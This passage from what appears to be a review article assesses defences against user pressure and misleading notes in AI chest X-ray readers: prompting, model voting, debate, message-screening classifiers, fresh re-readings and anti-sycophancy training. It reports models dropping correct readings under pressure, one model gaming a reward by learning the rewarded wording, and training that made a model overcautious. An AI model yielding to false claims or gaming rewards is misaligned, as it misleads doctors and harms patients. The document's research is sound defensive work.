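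The researchers attribute VIPER's effect to attention, the weight the model gives each part of its input. Under pressure, average attention to the user's persuasive words rose from 0.045 to 0.076, and VIPER lowered it to 0.052. The prompt to focus on the image lowered it almost as much, to 0.053, but recovered far fewer answers, so lower attention alone can't explain VIPER's effect.

VIPER adds little computation, since it needs only a longer prompt and a longer reply. The researchers claim that it doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy, but their results tables don't give VIPER's accuracy without pressure.

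### Letting several models vote

Wang and Li pooled the answers of their six models to reduce ordinary errors on chest X-rays. In the simplest version, the pooled answer includes a finding if enough models mention it. Two other versions give more weight to models whose stated confidence better matches their accuracy, or to models with a better record on that finding.

| Rule for reporting a finding | Absent findings reported | Present findings missed |
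|---|---|---|
| Any one model mentions it | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least two | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least three | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least four | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| Votes weighted by confidence record | 9.9% | 35.8% |
| Votes weighted by record on each finding | 5.0% | 51.9% |

The abstract says that the ensemble reduces fabrication by up to 84.8%. That figure compares the last row with the first row, which adds together everything that any of the six models invented, so it doesn't show how much a vote improves on a single model.

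Stricter rules also miss more disease. In these images, absent findings outnumber present ones by about 6.4 to 1. Requiring three models instead of one therefore removes about 4.4 invented findings for each extra miss. A hospital that considers a miss more than 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm would be worse off with the stricter rule.

Running six models costs about six times as much as running one, but three performed almost as well as six at half the price. Wang and Li suggest using a vote only as a first filter before a radiologist reads the image.

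They didn't test the ensemble under user pressure, and voting may not help if every model sees the same misleading text. In MC-CXR, the false preliminary note turned about 65% of correct readings into the finding it named. If three models each followed the note with that probability, independently of one another, at least two would follow it

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 72%

of the time. A majority vote would then be slightly easier to mislead than a single model. It could still help if some of the models saw only the image.

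In Wang and Li's study, asking about one finding at a time instead of requesting a full description lowered the share of answers with an error by 55 percentage points on average, and it needs no extra models. However, in Kim and colleagues' text-only test, Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned yes/no/maybe answers far more often than open-ended diagnoses, so asking this way might reduce ordinary errors but make manipulation easier.

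The other measure is to flag long answers. Of the answers with errors, 68.7% were longer than 745 characters, compared with 10.7% of those without. Length did not help detect errors on yes/no questions, and if a conversation leads a model to wrongly report "no effusion", that answer may also be too short to flag.

### Debate between models

Another approach is to have one copy of a model challenge another. In *Dialectic-Med* (Lu and Su, 2026), a "proponent" suggests a diagnosis and an "opponent" looks for visible signs that would contradict it. A separate image model finds the parts of the X-ray that best match those signs. A "mediator" then assesses the objection and tells the proponent how to revise the diagnosis. This process runs for up to three rounds.

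In one example, the proponent diagnoses pneumonia and describes patchy consolidation that isn't there. The opponent points to a raised left diaphragm, a sign that the lung has lost volume, and the final diagnosis is atelectasis.

Lu and Su found that debate improved accuracy with every model they tried. On difficult chest X-ray questions based on MIMIC-CXR, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 68.1% to 76.3% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 52.2% to 61.2%. With GPT-4o, the share of sentences containing an invented finding fell from 18.4% to 10.7%. Debate also raised the cost of running GPT-5.1 from $6.00 to $22.50 per 1,000 questions. Lu and Su warn that the added delay could limit the system's use in emergencies.

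With GPT-4o, the full system scores 72.5% in both the main results and the test of the system's components. GPT-4o alone scores 65.0% in the main results, but a single agent scores only 60.5% in the component test, so it is unclear whether the gain is 7.5 or 12 points.

The visual search seems to matter a lot. Without it, the debate scored 63.2%, below the higher of the two single-model figures. Debating in words alone may therefore be no better than asking one model once.

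Lu and Su's main tests don't include a user who insists on a wrong answer. The opponent might catch a false claim that the image clearly contradicts, but it also objects to correct diagnoses. When Lu and Su lowered the threshold for accepting an objection from 0.3 to 0.1, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 68.4% because the system rejected too many good answers.

### Screening messages and the problem of false alarms

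A classifier can also check the user's message before the main model replies. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tested one in text-only conversations where a simulated user kept pressing GPT-4.1-mini for unsafe medical advice. A second copy of GPT-4.1-mini sorted each message into one of five kinds of risk or marked it as harmless. If the classifier detected a risk, the software added a warning to the message.

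The warning cut unsafe replies from 78.8% to 26.6% at the fourth turn, though 46.1% of replies at the second turn were still unsafe. By the fourth turn, the classifier identified the right kind of risk less than half the time, but it rarely labelled a dangerous message as harmless, so even a warning about the wrong risk may have helped.

However, the classifier also flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts. A version of Claude used as a classifier flagged 16, but Sheoran and Hao didn't use it to protect the chatbot. The harmless prompts came from a test set built to resemble unsafe requests, so ordinary questions would probably cause fewer false alarms.

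The same method would be harder to apply to chest X-rays. A request for a drug dose can look risky on its own, whereas "my doctor said the fluid has gone" is harmless if it's true. A classifier would need the image or the patient's records to recognise it as misleading.

Even a much better detector would give mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulated, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 manipulated ones and wrongly flag 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, would be correct.

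In general, if a share π of conversations are manipulated, and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the others, the share of its alarms that are right is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

| Manipulated conversations | Correct alarms if *f* = 5% | Correct alarms if *f* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 65% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 95% |

If 1 in 1,000 conversations were manipulated and staff needed one minute to check each alarm, they would spend about 56 minutes for every manipulated conversation they found. For at least half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,100 honest conversations.

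A detector makes more sense where problems are common, such as in a hospital whose software often attaches outdated reports. It also makes more sense when an alarm triggers an automatic second check, which is much less disruptive than interrupting a doctor.

Adding a second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 1.8% to about 24% if staff saw only the conversations that both flagged. The pair would catch 81% of the manipulated conversations instead of 90%. These figures hold only if the detectors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both rely on the same text.

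### Reading the image again without the conversation

A fresh reading could serve as the second check. The software opens a new session, shows the model only the image and a neutral question, and compares the answer with the one from the conversation. If a user has persuaded the model to call a small effusion large, the new session should still describe it as small. This check requires the model to generate one more reply.

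Asking the model to look again in the same conversation may not work as well. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) swapped the image after a model had started reasoning, then asked the model to check its reasoning. The models did about equally well on both images when given each one separately, but 20% to 55% worse when their earlier text conflicted with the new image.

A fair test of a fresh reading must also control for the length and format of the conversation. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) describes a test that does this by asking the same question in a new session, after an earlier exchange, and after a filler exchange that contains no details of any image. If the filler also changes the answer, the content of the earlier exchange isn't the only cause.

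None of the chest X-ray studies above tests a fresh reading as a defence, although other studies may. MC-CXR's image-only condition amounts to a fresh reading, so its results give some idea of how the defence might perform. When the model had read the image correctly, the false preliminary note changed its answer 78.1% of the time on average, and comparing the two answers would have flagged each change. The true note changed 13.3% of the correct readings.

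False alarms are more common when the image-only reading is wrong. GPT-5.5 read 73 of the 240 images correctly from the image alone and 170 with the true note, so at least 97 answers (40% of the total) changed from wrong to right. Comparing them with a fresh reading of the image alone would have flagged all 97, because the comparison detects any answer that the added text changed, whether the text was true or false.

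So automatically replacing the conversation's answer with the fresh one would be risky. A safer design would show the doctor both readings, along with the note or message that came between them. The doctor could then check whether a real change in the patient explains the difference.

A fresh reading also cannot repair a wrong image-only reading, and even the best model in MC-CXR read only 35.8% of the images correctly. If a model misses a small effusion in both sessions, the two answers agree and nothing flags the error. The same is true if the misleading material is part of the image, like the one-word diagnosis that Güler and colleagues added to the corner of skin photographs, because the new session would receive the word too.

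Some alarms would also come from chance, because Felizzi and colleagues saw 5% to 8% of answers change when they repeated a question. Several fresh readings would help identify unstable answers but would cost more.

### Can training teach a model when to yield?

A model trained never to yield would keep its correct readings when users push back, but it could also reject valid corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both effects in four small text-only models. They followed each correct answer with a user insisting on a wrong one, and each wrong answer with a reference note supporting the right one.

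Before extra training, the models gave up between 17% and 74% of their correct answers under pressure, and corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones after reading the note. The researchers then used pairs of better and worse replies to train each model to withstand pressure, and tested it on four sets of questions. The training made the models yield less in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, by at least one measure, the model also became less likely to accept evidence.

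In one of the worst cases, a set of fact-checking questions, training made Llama 3.1 yield 33 percentage points less often but also accept evidence about 50 points less often. This trade-off is common but not inevitable. On questions about lesser-known people and works, the same training made the model yield 42 points less often and accept evidence about 10 points more often.

Training on both goals at once worked better, but still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues also found that the two behaviours share many internal components, which fits Shapira and colleagues' result that the behaviours share some weights. Adjusting the two behaviours separately inside the model brought only modest gains, and not in every model.

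Three studies discussed earlier, by Shapira and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues, also measured in some form how models respond to both false suggestions and valid corrections. None of the published results for VIPER, the ensembles, Dialectic-Med or the classifier includes a case in which the user is right and the model is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues continued the conversation after wrong answers, but their user agreed with the model, so they didn't test corrections either.

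A low flip rate could therefore come from a model that judges evidence well or from one that ignores the user. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, make a similar point from about 760,000 controlled trials with eleven frontier models. Some models kept their answer when a user asserted the opposite but gave way when the user only questioned it. Others did the reverse, so a model's rank on one test was almost unrelated to its rank on the other. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work.

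Ignoring all added text has a drawback too. The earlier estimate from MC-CXR implies that GPT-5.5 is more accurate with notes than without them unless about two thirds of the notes are false. Checking where a note came from would keep more of that benefit than teaching the model to distrust every note.

Training against reliance on text can also fail. Hong and Quan tried to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use the image by rewarding answers it gave with the real image over those it gave with a blank one. Overall accuracy fell only from 72.1% to 71.1%, but their measure of answering without relying on the image rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. The model seems to have learned the wording of the rewarded answers. A second attempt, which rewarded successful step-by-step reasoning, lowered accuracy to 61.4% and made the model overcautious on yes/no questions.

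More medical training doesn't reliably help either. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) found that medical training and larger model size made changes of diagnosis less common but didn't eliminate them, whereas the medical models in the VIPER study gave in the most. These results may differ partly because of the kind of pressure applied. In Aranya and Desai's test, the medical model LLaVA-Med kept 22% to 37% of its correct answers when one senior radiologist disagreed, but only 3% to 5% when a panel of five did.

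### What should a developer have to test?

A useful test would report how often the model changes a correct reading, how often it accepts a valid correction, and how accurate it is when nobody challenges it. It would measure exaggeration and concealment separately, and include misleading notes as well as insistent users. A defence that improves one of these figures can easily worsen another, as happened with the ensembles and the training experiments.

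The research above doesn't show whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU AI Act or any other regulator or law requires such a test for a chest X-ray dialogue tool. Answering that would require checking the legal texts and the regulators' guidance. A general duty to make a product safe or robust might cover manipulation without specifying a test for it, so a hospital would still need to ask the developer which kinds of pressure it tested.
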